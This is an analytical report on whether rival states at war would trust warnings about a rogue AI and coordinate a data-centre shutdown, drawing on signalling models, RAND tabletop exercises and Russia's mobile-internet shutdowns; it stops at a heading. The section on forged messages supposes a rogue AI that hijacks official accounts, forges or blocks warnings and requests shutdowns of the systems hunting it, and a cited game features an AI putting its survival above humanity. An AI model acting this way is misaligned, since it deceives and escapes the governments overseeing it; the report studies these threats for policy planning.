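A government may disbelieve a warning even when it is true. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why German leaders in July 1914 did not find out from Russia and Britain whether those countries would fight. Russia did tell them on 21 July, when its foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound resolute whether or not it intended to fight, and three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Soviet government in 1941 and the Russian government in 2024 also dismissed true warnings.

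Fearon's model shows why the German reaction was reasonable. In the model, a defender announces what it would fight for, and then a challenger decides how much to take. If the announcement could influence the challenger, the defender would always say whatever made the challenger take the least. The challenger therefore learns nothing from the announcement and tries to take the same amount whatever the defender says.

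A state that asks its enemy to shut down has to admit that it has lost control of machines on its own territory, but this admission doesn't make the request more believable. States at war don't usually reveal their weaknesses, because an enemy can exploit them. A state that has made up the loss of control doesn't face that danger, so it can make the admission more safely than an honest state can.

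### How far a warning should change the receiver's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let h be the chance that the enemy sends the message if the threat is real, and f the chance that it sends the same message if there is no threat. Then

new p = (old p × h) / (old p × h + (1 − old p) × f).

Suppose officials start with a p of 10%, and an honest enemy facing a real threat would send the request 90% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the threat would be real in 100, and the enemy would send 90 true warnings. If a deceiver sends the request 20% of the time, the other 900 situations produce 180 false warnings, so one warning in three is true. The table gives this result and two others, with L at 1,000. In the last row, an honest enemy goes first 90% of the time.

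| What the enemy does | f | New p | pL | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a request that a deceiver would send just as readily | 90% | 10% | 100 | Stay on (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Sends a request that a deceiver would usually not risk | 20% | 33% | 333 | Shut down if it expects the enemy to (stag hunt) |
| Shuts down its own data centres first | 2% | 83% | 833 | Shut down whatever the enemy does |

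These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often states would lie about a rogue AI. f should also include honest mistakes, in which the enemy's experts report a rogue AI that doesn't exist.

Officials who see a 33% chance that the warning is true may still do best to act on it. Suppose that honest enemies keep their promise and deceivers never do. One time in three, the AI is real, both states shut down, and the receiver gains 380. Two times in three, the warning is false, and the receiver shuts down alone and loses 40. On average it gains 100, compared with 27 if it stays on. But the leader who gives the order should expect to have been fooled two times in three, and a public that judges by results would not easily forgive that.

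### Motives for a false request

If a deceiver risks nothing by sending the request, it has no reason to send it less often than an honest state, and the receiver's estimate stays at 10%. The estimate can rise to 33% only if something deters deceivers. In peacetime, reputation might deter them, since a state that lies today may need its rival to believe it next year. In a war that could decide its future, a state may be willing to sacrifice its reputation for one well-timed lie.

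In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a state more reason to suspect an enemy's request to shut down. They expect rival powers to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state dominance, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that degrade a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

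If they are right, an enemy always wants the receiver's data centres shut down, with or without a rogue AI. Persuading the receiver to turn them off would achieve the same thing as a strike without risking the enemy's pilots. The symptoms described in the request, such as a misbehaving model or an unfamiliar program on a server, could also be the enemy's own sabotage. Kreps and colleagues point out that cyberattacks and sabotage may remain covert. If these doubts raised f from 20% to 50%, the same request would lift the receiver's belief only to 17%, barely inside the stag hunt range.

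But an enemy could also have an honest motive for asking. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so its rivals have good reason to want that AI stopped. A sincere enemy might fire missiles if its request went unanswered, and the receiver would have trouble telling a plea from an ultimatum. An enemy with good sabotage tools might also attack the AI without asking, which would make honest requests rarer.

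### Whether the laws of war forbid a false warning

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids perfidy but permits ruses. It defines perfidy as "acts inviting the confidence of an adversary", in the wording reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on war crimes. The adversary must come to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles it to protection or obliges it to give protection, and the deceiver must intend to betray that belief. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre for cyber defence, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses.

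A false warning about a rogue AI looks like misinformation. It makes the enemy believe that there is a danger, rather than that someone has legal protection. A commander who announces an imaginary minefield does much the same.

How a false warning is delivered could affect whether it counts as perfidy. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* lists feigning an intention to negotiate under a flag of truce as perfidy, along with misusing the emblems of the United Nations or neutral states. A deceiver who sent envoys under such a flag to discuss a joint shutdown, or who forged the warning in the name of a UN agency, would be much closer to perfidy. The Ukrainian Red Cross adds that a ruse must not break other rules of humanitarian law. Lawyers might use this condition against a false warning designed to make a country black out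 its own hospitals, though the deceiver would reply that the country carried out the shutdown itself.

Even a perfidious warning might be legal, because Article 37 prohibits only perfidy that kills, injures or captures an adversary. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross could not win support for a complete prohibition. If a false warning led to a shutdown that caused a lost battle a day later, prosecutors would have to link the soldiers' deaths to the warning. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, a law article, argues that the current rules fail to prevent malicious appeals to legal protection.

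The law therefore does little to lower f. States could change that before a war by agreeing on a special form of AI warning and treating its misuse like misuse of a white flag. A deceiver would then risk losing a channel it might later need for its own surrender or ceasefire, though a state facing defeat might take that risk anyway.

### Going first

A sender can act as well as talk, but Fearon explains that a signal must have a downside that would deter a bluffing state if it is to be informative. Andrew Kydd applies this idea to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

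A real shutdown meets this condition. At a pL of 300, an honest state that shuts down first loses 25 if the enemy stays on and gains 100 if the enemy follows, so going first is worthwhile if it thinks the enemy is at least 20% likely to follow. A deceiver knows there is no rogue AI. It loses 40 if it shuts down alone and 20 even if the enemy follows, so it can profit only by faking the shutdown or by switching back on before the enemy does.

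Shutting down first also makes the receiver's decision easier. Once the enemy's systems are really off, a pL of 143 is enough to justify following. A starting belief of 10% would reach that level even if deceivers also shut down first 60% of the time.

An enemy could also fake a shutdown by switching off data centres that were already idle because they were obsolete, under repair or short of power, or by moving its military work elsewhere first. It could disconnect a site from the grid in full view of satellites and run the machines on generators. If deceivers could fake a shutdown in such ways 30% of the time, the receiver's belief in the request would reach 25% instead of 83%. Worse, the receiver could no longer count on the enemy's systems being down. It might learn more from the front line than from the data centres, because a sacrifice that grounded the enemy's drones and made its artillery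 less accurate would be harder to fake.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played in pairs over two rounds. Hostile players had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the rest had those of a stag hunt. No player knew the other's type. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60% of cooperative first moves came from players who were not hostile. When it was worth twice as much as the second, nearly 85% did. Cooperation was weaker evidence of a player's type when the first round was worth little, because hostile players could also cooperate without giving up much.

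Kydd's model implies that two well-meaning states can always find a suitable signal, however suspicious they are at first, but the experimental results were less encouraging. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being well-meaning, pairs in which both were well-meaning failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even with moderate first-round stakes. A government that initially sees only a 10% chance that its enemy is well-meaning is more suspicious than any of these players.

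Kydd's remedy for deep distrust is to begin with smaller stakes. One state might turn off a single data centre, wait for the other to match it, and then go on to the next, but the AI would keep spreading in the meantime. If its spread halves the benefit of a shutdown every week, the pL needed to escape the prisoner's dilemma rises from 143 to 286 after one week and to 571 after two. A receiver whose pL is 333 would have about eight and a half days before joining even a trustworthy partner stopped being worthwhile.

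An honest enemy may also decide that going first is too risky. If only 30% of honest states and 2% of deceivers went first, a first move would raise the receiver's belief that the enemy is honest to 63%. More importantly, not going first would be only weak evidence that the enemy is lying.

The problem continues after both sides have shut down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites another cause of war from Fearon: states cannot commit themselves to a bargain. Here, each state would be tempted to restart a few hours early and would know that the other was tempted too. A step that takes weeks to reverse, such as removing components from the machines, would be more convincing than turning them off, but it would leave an honest state exposed for weeks if it turned out to have been wrong.

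### Evidence on the receiver's own machines

The most useful thing an enemy could send might be a list of compromised accounts, code that the AI leaves behind, and addresses its copies report to. The receiver could then search its own machines with its own tools, without trusting anyone's word. Suppose such a search would find traces 90% of the time if the AI were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A receiver that had put the chance of a real rogue AI at 33% would raise it to 82% after finding traces, just enough to shut down alone.

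But a capable enemy could plant the traces. Its hackers may already be inside the receiver's networks, and the traces they leave can look much like those of an AI that uses the same methods to break in. If a lying enemy could plant traces that the search would find half the time, the same discovery would raise the receiver's belief only to 47%. Traces would be stronger evidence if they predated the war or turned up in systems the enemy had no reason to enter.

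An enemy that names infected accounts inside the receiver's defence ministry also reveals that it has been spying there, and the receiver will cut off its access. No sensible security team would run a detection program supplied by the enemy, so the enemy would have to describe the traces in plain text, and searching for them would take time. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own agents and no reason to suspect a trick, took about a day to connect them with the Hugging Face break-in.

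An honest state may even hold back its best evidence. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) studies a state that can prove whether or not it has weapons of mass destruction, facing a stronger state that might attack. An unarmed state will invite inspectors if it knows the stronger state acts only out of fear, and an armed state will display its weapons if it knows the stronger state acts out of greed. In both cases, the stronger state can infer the truth if the other state proves nothing. But a state that can't tell whether its opponent is fearful or greedy may prefer to prove nothing. The same could be true of a government whose command network is full of rogue agents. Proof would persuade a frightened enemy to join a shutdown, but an opportunistic enemy would learn from it exactly when to attack.

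### Inspectors and go-betweens

Inspectors could check that the enemy's machines were off and that the AI had been running on them. But few governments would let enemy officers into their data centres during a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an agreement to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and carry on. They recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals as part of deterrence. If states did this in peacetime, they would at least know what one another's facilities normally looked like, and a shutdown would be harder to fake.

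Using a neutral mediator might reveal less. Farrell and Rabin observe that a mediator can collect private information from both sides and promise to pass on only part of it, depending on what the other side has said. A neutral country's engineers could take samples of suspicious code from both states and report only whether they matched, so neither government would learn where the other had found its samples. The enemy's hackers could still have put the same code in both places, but inventing a threat would take more work. The two governments would have to agree on the engineers before the crisis and get the samples to them without using infected networks.

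### Messages that the AI forges or blocks

The analysis so far assumes that only the two governments send messages. A rogue AI that had taken over official accounts could send them too. It could withdraw a genuine request, falsely report that the other side had restarted, or issue repeated false alarms so that nobody believed the real one. It might even request a shutdown itself, if the data centres in question were running the programs used to find it.

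Simply blocking messages would do harm. If half of all honest requests never arrived, the requests that did arrive would be weaker evidence, because a larger share of them would be false. With f at 20%, a request would raise belief to 20% instead of 33%. Silence would also be weaker evidence that the enemy was not worried, since it might have been trying to call for days.

Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 paper suggests that a hostile third party can do damage even when everyone knows what it wants. In their model, an extremist who favours conflict makes public statements before two leaders choose between peaceful and aggressive action. The leaders can't safely ignore the extremist, because each expects the other to react. Both end up worse off than they would be without the extremist, and even the extremist's silence makes them more aggressive. The model assumes the extremist knows one leader's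 private intentions, as an AI might if it had read a government's correspondence.

If officials recognised a message as a forgery, they would have evidence that something capable was at work, but they could just as easily blame the enemy's hackers. To know that a message was genuine, they would need a channel that the AI could not reach, such as envoys meeting in a neutral capital or a dedicated line kept off every shared network. That channel would have to keep working during the shutdown, when each government would most need to know whether the other had kept its promise.

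## Crisis exercises with officials and analysts

The models show how a shutdown decision depends on what officials believe, but not what real officials would believe or how they would argue about the decision. Tabletop exercises, in which people receive a fictional briefing and discuss what they would do, offer some evidence on this. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a rogue AI that has spread around the world.

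### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Participants represented the interests of their assigned post but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held it.

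RAND set the story in late 2025 or early 2026, a few months after the runs began. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, but they don't communicate and nobody knows their goals.

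| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, some as deputy secretaries, and 11 of those 17 played in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually report how many runs a point came up in but not which ones, and they report no votes, so a reader can't tell whether the officials' views differed from the analysts'. The most useful findings are therefore those that came up in all four runs.

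### What the players wanted to switch off

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from further attack, but they doubted that the US government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Because private companies own and operate the machines, and many of the robots might be imported, the government would need help from companies at home and abroad. Some players thought off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, in case the software was compromised. In two runs, players worried about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

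The players also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. They had none, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers so much of the economy that it hardly narrows the choice. They favoured a shutdown while still asking how much social and economic harm their emergency measures would do.

The players wanted precise ways to stop the riskiest robots, vehicles and control systems without stopping everything. They wanted stronger cyberdefences for military command and communications, and Smith and colleagues record no proposal to switch those systems off. At least some players in every run also wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. These preferences amount to a partial shutdown that leaves military command and communications running, which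 helps only if the rogue AI has not reached military computers.

The players called some measures "no-regret" responses, meaning that they would take them whoever had made the attack. One was isolating data centres that might be compromised. A compromised data centre is dangerous whether the intruder is a foreign army, a terrorist group or a rogue AI, so the government can act before it knows who is to blame. If officials at war reasoned the same way, they could act in the first days, when a shutdown is most likely to work.

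But a state at war could easily regret isolating a data centre. Its computers might be managing the army's supplies, and the alarm might be false. If the rule is to isolate any data centre that looks compromised, an enemy could also get important ones isolated just by making them look compromised.

By the second turn, the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They still wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. However, Vermeer, a co-author of the report, had found the effect of such weapons on computers highly uncertain.

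### China as culprit or partner

The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread further.

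They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close technical cooperation. Players in every run suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI attacks to their source.

In the second turn, the players received confirmation that AI agents were responsible, which in the model's terms raised p almost to 1. Players in every run then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. Officials at war are unlikely to get such clear confirmation within a week, especially if the evidence comes from the enemy. A government that had spent the week mobilising against China would also find it much harder to ask for China's help.

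Even in peacetime, the players feared that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this while the United States dealt with the cyberattack. At the same time, they wanted China's help against the AI.

Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players more willing to take aggressive or preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This could make an early shutdown more likely if they blamed an AI, or military action more likely if they blamed China.

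Players in every run wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI set up before any crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary lines would be unreliable. Two states at war would need an existing channel even more, since they may have withdrawn their ambassadors and would have little reason to trust a new line that the other side proposes.

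### Exercises that put an AI lead at stake

None of the Robot Insurgency players had to give up an advantage over a rival to stop the AI, but players in other exercises have faced something closer to that choice.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND exercise, which did not involve a rogue AI. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A US company then claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for government support.

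Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the US advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All had the same briefing, so the disagreement came from how they weighed the two dangers. A shutdown decision could also depend on who is in office, and an enemy that wanted a joint shutdown would have to guess which danger the officials receiving its message feared more.

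Governments may also hesitate to act against an AI developer they have supported. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. This was one of six problems that dominated the discussion in every session.

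The European officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. They also debated whether to share intelligence widely, including with potential adversaries, or only with trusted allies. People controlled FlowGPT, so these sessions were not about a rogue AI. But if officials hesitate over a subsidised company in peacetime, they would probably hesitate longer over one whose models their army was using in battle.

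Results from a longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, are more discouraging. Typically, four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and AI companies for four to five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. Teams could delay deploying an AI system because of safety concerns, but none ever did. They often broke their agreements, and the team in second place would attack the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that states in conflict would reach an agreement.

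These results seem to conflict with RAND's, but the players faced different choices. In Intelligence Rising, the danger from AI was still to come, while a delay would immediately weaken a team's position against rivals in the same room. In the Robot Insurgency, people had already died, and nobody in the room was playing a rival. A state that had a rogue AI on its networks during a war would face both the visible harm and the rival. Intelligence Rising suggests that the state could easily put the rivalry first, at least until the harm was obvious. This evidence is weaker than 43 games might imply, because it consists of patterns recalled by facilitators, who also influence the games and whose own views may affect what they remember.

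In another game, based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very fast AI progress, one player acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if forced to choose. A different roll could have produced a harmless AI, so whether the other players were right to be cautious depended partly on luck.

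This design fills a gap in RAND's exercise, where the agents could not respond to anything the players did. But Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people for their forecast, but we can't tell from it how often players chose to stop an AI when that meant giving up a military lead.

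### How far the results apply to a war

The United States was not at war in the Robot Insurgency exercise, so the players could recommend a shutdown without harming a war effort. Their support for a shutdown is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in wartime. Their doubts about carrying it out are much more relevant to wartime, because a war wouldn't help a government find infected machines or persuade foreign manufacturers to switch them off.

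RAND's exercise also had no Chinese team. When players recommended working with Beijing, nobody could refuse, set conditions, or promise to help and then exploit the result. The players sought the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt without having to consider whether China would cooperate.

No enemy asked the players to shut down either, so the exercise provides no direct evidence on whether officials would believe such a request. The closest evidence comes from the first turn, when players in every run tried to work out who was to blame and considered whether it was China. The culprits were AI agents acting on their own. This suggests that officials would at least consider whether a hostile state was behind a rogue AI's behaviour, even before that state sent them a suspicious message.

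Other exercises have included an active enemy but no rogue AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran one on 21 July 2026 and described it in *Red Kraken*. Members of two House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Defense One (2026) reported the same month on a war game about Taiwan in which participants had to choose which networks to defend first and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Players thinking about a war with China instinctively try to keep networks running.

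At least one government exercise may have come closer to the wartime question. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, organised a simulation of an AI arms race with China that included real wars and the possible arrival of AGI, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The simulation's results are classified.

The small number of runs is another weakness. People in a group influence one another, so the Robot Insurgency provides something closer to four independent observations than 50. If only half of all such groups would favour a shutdown, four in a row would still do so about 6% of the time. RAND also slightly changed the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs.

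### Whether the scenario steers the players

The idea of a shutdown came partly from the exercise itself. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. The players also discussed courses of action that fictional staff had prepared for them, so a shutdown was likely to come up. The doubts about whether the government could do it are more informative, because nothing in the summary prompts them.

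Smith and colleagues say they designed the scenario to emphasise loss of control. The project's funding included gifts from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long-standing supporters of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings. Even so, an exercise that begins with a disaster can't show how likely officials would be to recognise a real one, or how often they would shut down systems over a false alarm.

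Lawson (2026) makes a broader criticism in *The Day After 2*, an essay mainly about AI companies that rehearse the aftermath of a catastrophe. The essay traces the practice to RAND, which developed its "Day After" method in the 1990s. The Robot Insurgency uses a version of that method. Lawson argues that such scenarios are often persuasive fiction that treats catastrophe as inevitable, assumes the public will panic, and uses fear to win support for policies that benefit whoever tells the story.

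One of Lawson's examples is a 1996 RAND study in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the 2026 war with Iran, Lawson writes, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Reports on AI exercises can also move quickly from a scenario to a call for action. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a one-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office. CIGI's report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments act immediately, although it describes its findings as preliminary.

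Lawson accepts that planning is valuable and that some political scientists are making war games more systematic. The criticism applies most strongly to people who treat a scenario as evidence that the disaster is coming. It applies less to the observation that players found no plan for a shutdown, because that doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is.

After 52 runs of nine scenarios, Rich Girven described the goal of RAND's exercise series as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since done hundreds of runs, according to its page on *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a later scenario about AI and biological threats, which had ten runs and 119 participants. More runs make it easier to tell a common reaction from the habits of one group, but they can't correct for something every run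 leaves out.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders should prepare for crises because they rarely get to choose them. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they write, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these events might take. Smith and colleagues add that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, because the players' disagreements show what they need to find out.

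For future runs of the Robot Insurgency, RAND planned to give some players a way to attribute the attack quickly and to give others ready-made plans to criticise. Both changes would help show whether better preparation makes a shutdown more likely. To test the wartime decision, the designers would also need a second team trying to win the war and able to send true or false warnings about the AI.

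## Observation: wartime shutdowns of a state's own networks and power plants

The players in RAND's exercise could recommend a shutdown without weakening an army in the field. Some real governments have switched off parts of their own networks during a war, and in one case a nuclear power plant. These cases show what governments at war were willing to switch off, what they kept running, and how much harm to their own people they accepted. None of the shutdowns was a response to an AI, so they can't show whether officials would believe an AI had gone rogue or fear it enough to shut anything down.

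### Russia's mobile internet

Russia has shut down its own networks in wartime on by far the largest scale. Officials restricted mobile internet in 40 regions during the May holidays of 2025, according to The Insider's *We're back to good old text messages*, and such restrictions have since become routine. The stated reason is defense against drones. A drone with a SIM card can use a cellular network to stay in touch with its operator or work out where it is, and it loses that connection when the authorities switch off mobile data.

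The shutdowns multiplied after Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, in which Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with more than a hundred small drones. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* reports that Ukraine guided these drones over mobile internet. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the anti-censorship Internet Protection Society, told The Insider that this was a misunderstanding, because military airfields have barely any mobile coverage.

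Na Svyazi, a Russian project that monitors outages, counted 655 shutdowns in June 2025, at least 1,470 in the first three weeks of July and about 11,900 over the whole year. The digital rights group Access Now recorded 296 worldwide in 2024, but the two counts are probably not comparable. Several Russian regions had exactly 21 shutdowns in those three weeks, which suggests that Na Svyazi counts each affected region once a day. If so, about 70 regions lost mobile internet on an average day in that period. *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that 59 regions lost it on 21 September 2026.

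Russian authorities can easily order a mobile internet shutdown. Klimarev describes two methods. A regional emergency headquarters can declare a drone threat and write to the mobile operators, or the authorities can use traffic-filtering equipment that the state regulator controls independently of the operators. In the summer of 2025, mayors, governors and local emergency officials could all demand a shutdown, and nobody told the operators clearly when to restore service. Some operators stayed online because they missed the order or carried it out incorrectly. In February 2026, President Putin signed a law that requires operators to suspend service when the FSB, the security service, asks them to, according to The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns*.

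The Brown University paper on US law found no quick lawful way to disconnect even one data centre. Russia's experience suggests that a government at war can remove such legal obstacles within months if it wants to. But Russia's method, shutting down mobile internet, would do little against a rogue AI, because data centres don't depend on mobile networks. Fixed lines have mostly stayed on, although the authorities have throttled broadband in some cities. In November 2026, Meduza also reported unexplained disruptions to home internet in Moscow and St Petersburg.

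The government has also tried to keep selected services running. Antoniuk's *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (2026) reports that during two summits in Moscow in October 2026, the digital ministry said voice calls, Wi-Fi and an approved list of websites would remain available. The list includes government sites, banks, online marketplaces and Russian social media.

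During the outages in central Moscow in March 2026, however, one resident lost the approved services too. Members of parliament could not use their chamber's Wi-Fi or Max, the messaging app the government promotes, and the Kremlin's spokesman said the presidential administration had gone back to landlines. State purchases of landline phones tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026).

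The people who lose service in these accounts are shopkeepers, taxi drivers, factory workers and politicians. None are air-defence crews, whose work the measure is meant to make easier. But an army that had lost something it needed would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that the military was unaffected.

### What the shutdowns cost Russians

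The Internet Protection Society estimates that an hour without internet and mobile service can cost regional economies up to 750 million roubles (€8.2 million). The Moscow Times cites unnamed experts who put businesses' losses from the March outages in Moscow at 3 to 5 billion roubles ($38–63 million) over the first five days. The Warsaw think tank OSW gives a similar preliminary figure of about 1 billion roubles a day in *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), and adds that the true cost may be several times higher because companies must also pay to adapt.

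At the Internet Protection Society's rate, Moscow would have lost that billion in 80 minutes. That rate is a maximum for a more complete loss of service, and the society campaigns against shutdowns, so the Moscow estimates are probably a better guide to a typical day. They amount to less than a dollar a day per resident. A government already paying for a major war can sustain losses of that size for a long time, though they fall mostly on small businesses.

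Russian shops must check milk, water and medicines against a national digital labelling system before selling them, so shops that relied on mobile internet could not sell these goods during a shutdown, even for cash. Some small regional pharmacies closed. Other people adapted fairly quickly by using paper maps, banknotes and text messages.

Some of the harm was more serious. On 1 July 2025, Ukrainian drones struck the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 35. No siren sounded, and residents could not read warnings on Telegram because the mobile internet was off. Na Svyazi argued that the shutdown had not diverted the drones, but that a timely warning could have saved lives.

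It is hard to say how many such deaths the shutdowns caused, because Russian officials often leave the sirens off as well. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated that at least 36 civilians died in the summer of 2026 in strikes during which no siren sounded. The shutdowns make silent sirens more dangerous by removing the channel people turn to instead. In Cheboksary in September 2026, some residents received no alert and others received dozens of identical ones.

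Exempting a service from a shutdown may not keep it working. The emergency ministry's app is on the approved list, but its notifications may still fail because they travel through Google's infrastructure, which is not on the list. A government that tried to spare hospitals during a shutdown of data centres could make the same mistake by leaving a hospital's computers on but switching off a remote service they need.

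### Whether the shutdowns stop drones

The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compared shutdowns with reported drone attacks from 1 May to 18 June 2025. Only 78 of the 200 shutdowns coincided with an attack, and 26 regions with no reported drones lost mobile internet. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that the border regions of Belgorod and Oryol had fewer shutdowns than Yakutia, even though Yakutia is more than 5,000 kilometres from the fighting.

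Ukrainian analysts counted 23 successful strikes in March 2025, 11 in April, 21 in May and at least 15 in the first 18 days of June. These counts are not evidence that the shutdowns worked, but the shutdowns may still have prevented some strikes, since nobody knows how many drones would have got through with the networks on.

People who know the technology disagree about how well shutdowns stop drones. An anonymous regional official called them fairly effective, and the head of a Russian drone company said that drones had stopped hitting their targets. The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi replied that long-range drones don't rely on mobile internet. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian cyberlawyer who criticises the shutdowns, accepts that they prevent some attacks but points out that the number of attacks has still grown. Drones can also navigate by satellite or be controlled by radio,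 so shutdowns probably stop some types of drone and hardly affect others.

Klimarev thinks officials mistakenly concluded that the shutdown had worked because no drone came after they switched off the internet, although perhaps no drone had been on its way. Officials who shut down a network to stop a rogue AI could easily make the same mistake if the AI happened to be quiet for a few days.

Russian officials have been willing to act on weak evidence. In The Insider's sample, 61% of shutdowns had no matching attack. In the earlier example, the receiver of an enemy's request had to tolerate a similar share of false warnings, two in three. But the incentives differ. A Russian governor who leaves the network on during a strike has to explain this to the Kremlin, while an unnecessary shutdown mostly annoys the public. Darbinyan calls the shutdowns "acts of desperation" by regional officials who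 don't know what else to do. A leader who switched off the army's computers over a false alarm would have to justify a much more serious mistake than a governor who shut down a network unnecessarily.

Drones may not be the only reason for the shutdowns. OSW argues that security is largely a pretext and that the government is testing a system in which Russians can reach only approved websites. A source in the digital ministry told the newspaper RBC that the Moscow outages were such a test. Klimarev, a critic of the government, thought it was too early to conclude that the restrictions would become permanent, and said the Moscow outages resembled those that protect military sites elsewhere.

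Both motives can be real, and each makes the other easier to act on, because a shutdown that disrupts some drones and also gives the security services more control has two groups of supporters inside the state. OSW reports that economic officials and business leaders objected and that propaganda officials feared losing their audiences, but the shutdowns continued. A shutdown aimed at a rogue AI would have fewer supporters, because it would take computing away from the security services too.

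### Iran's wartime blackouts

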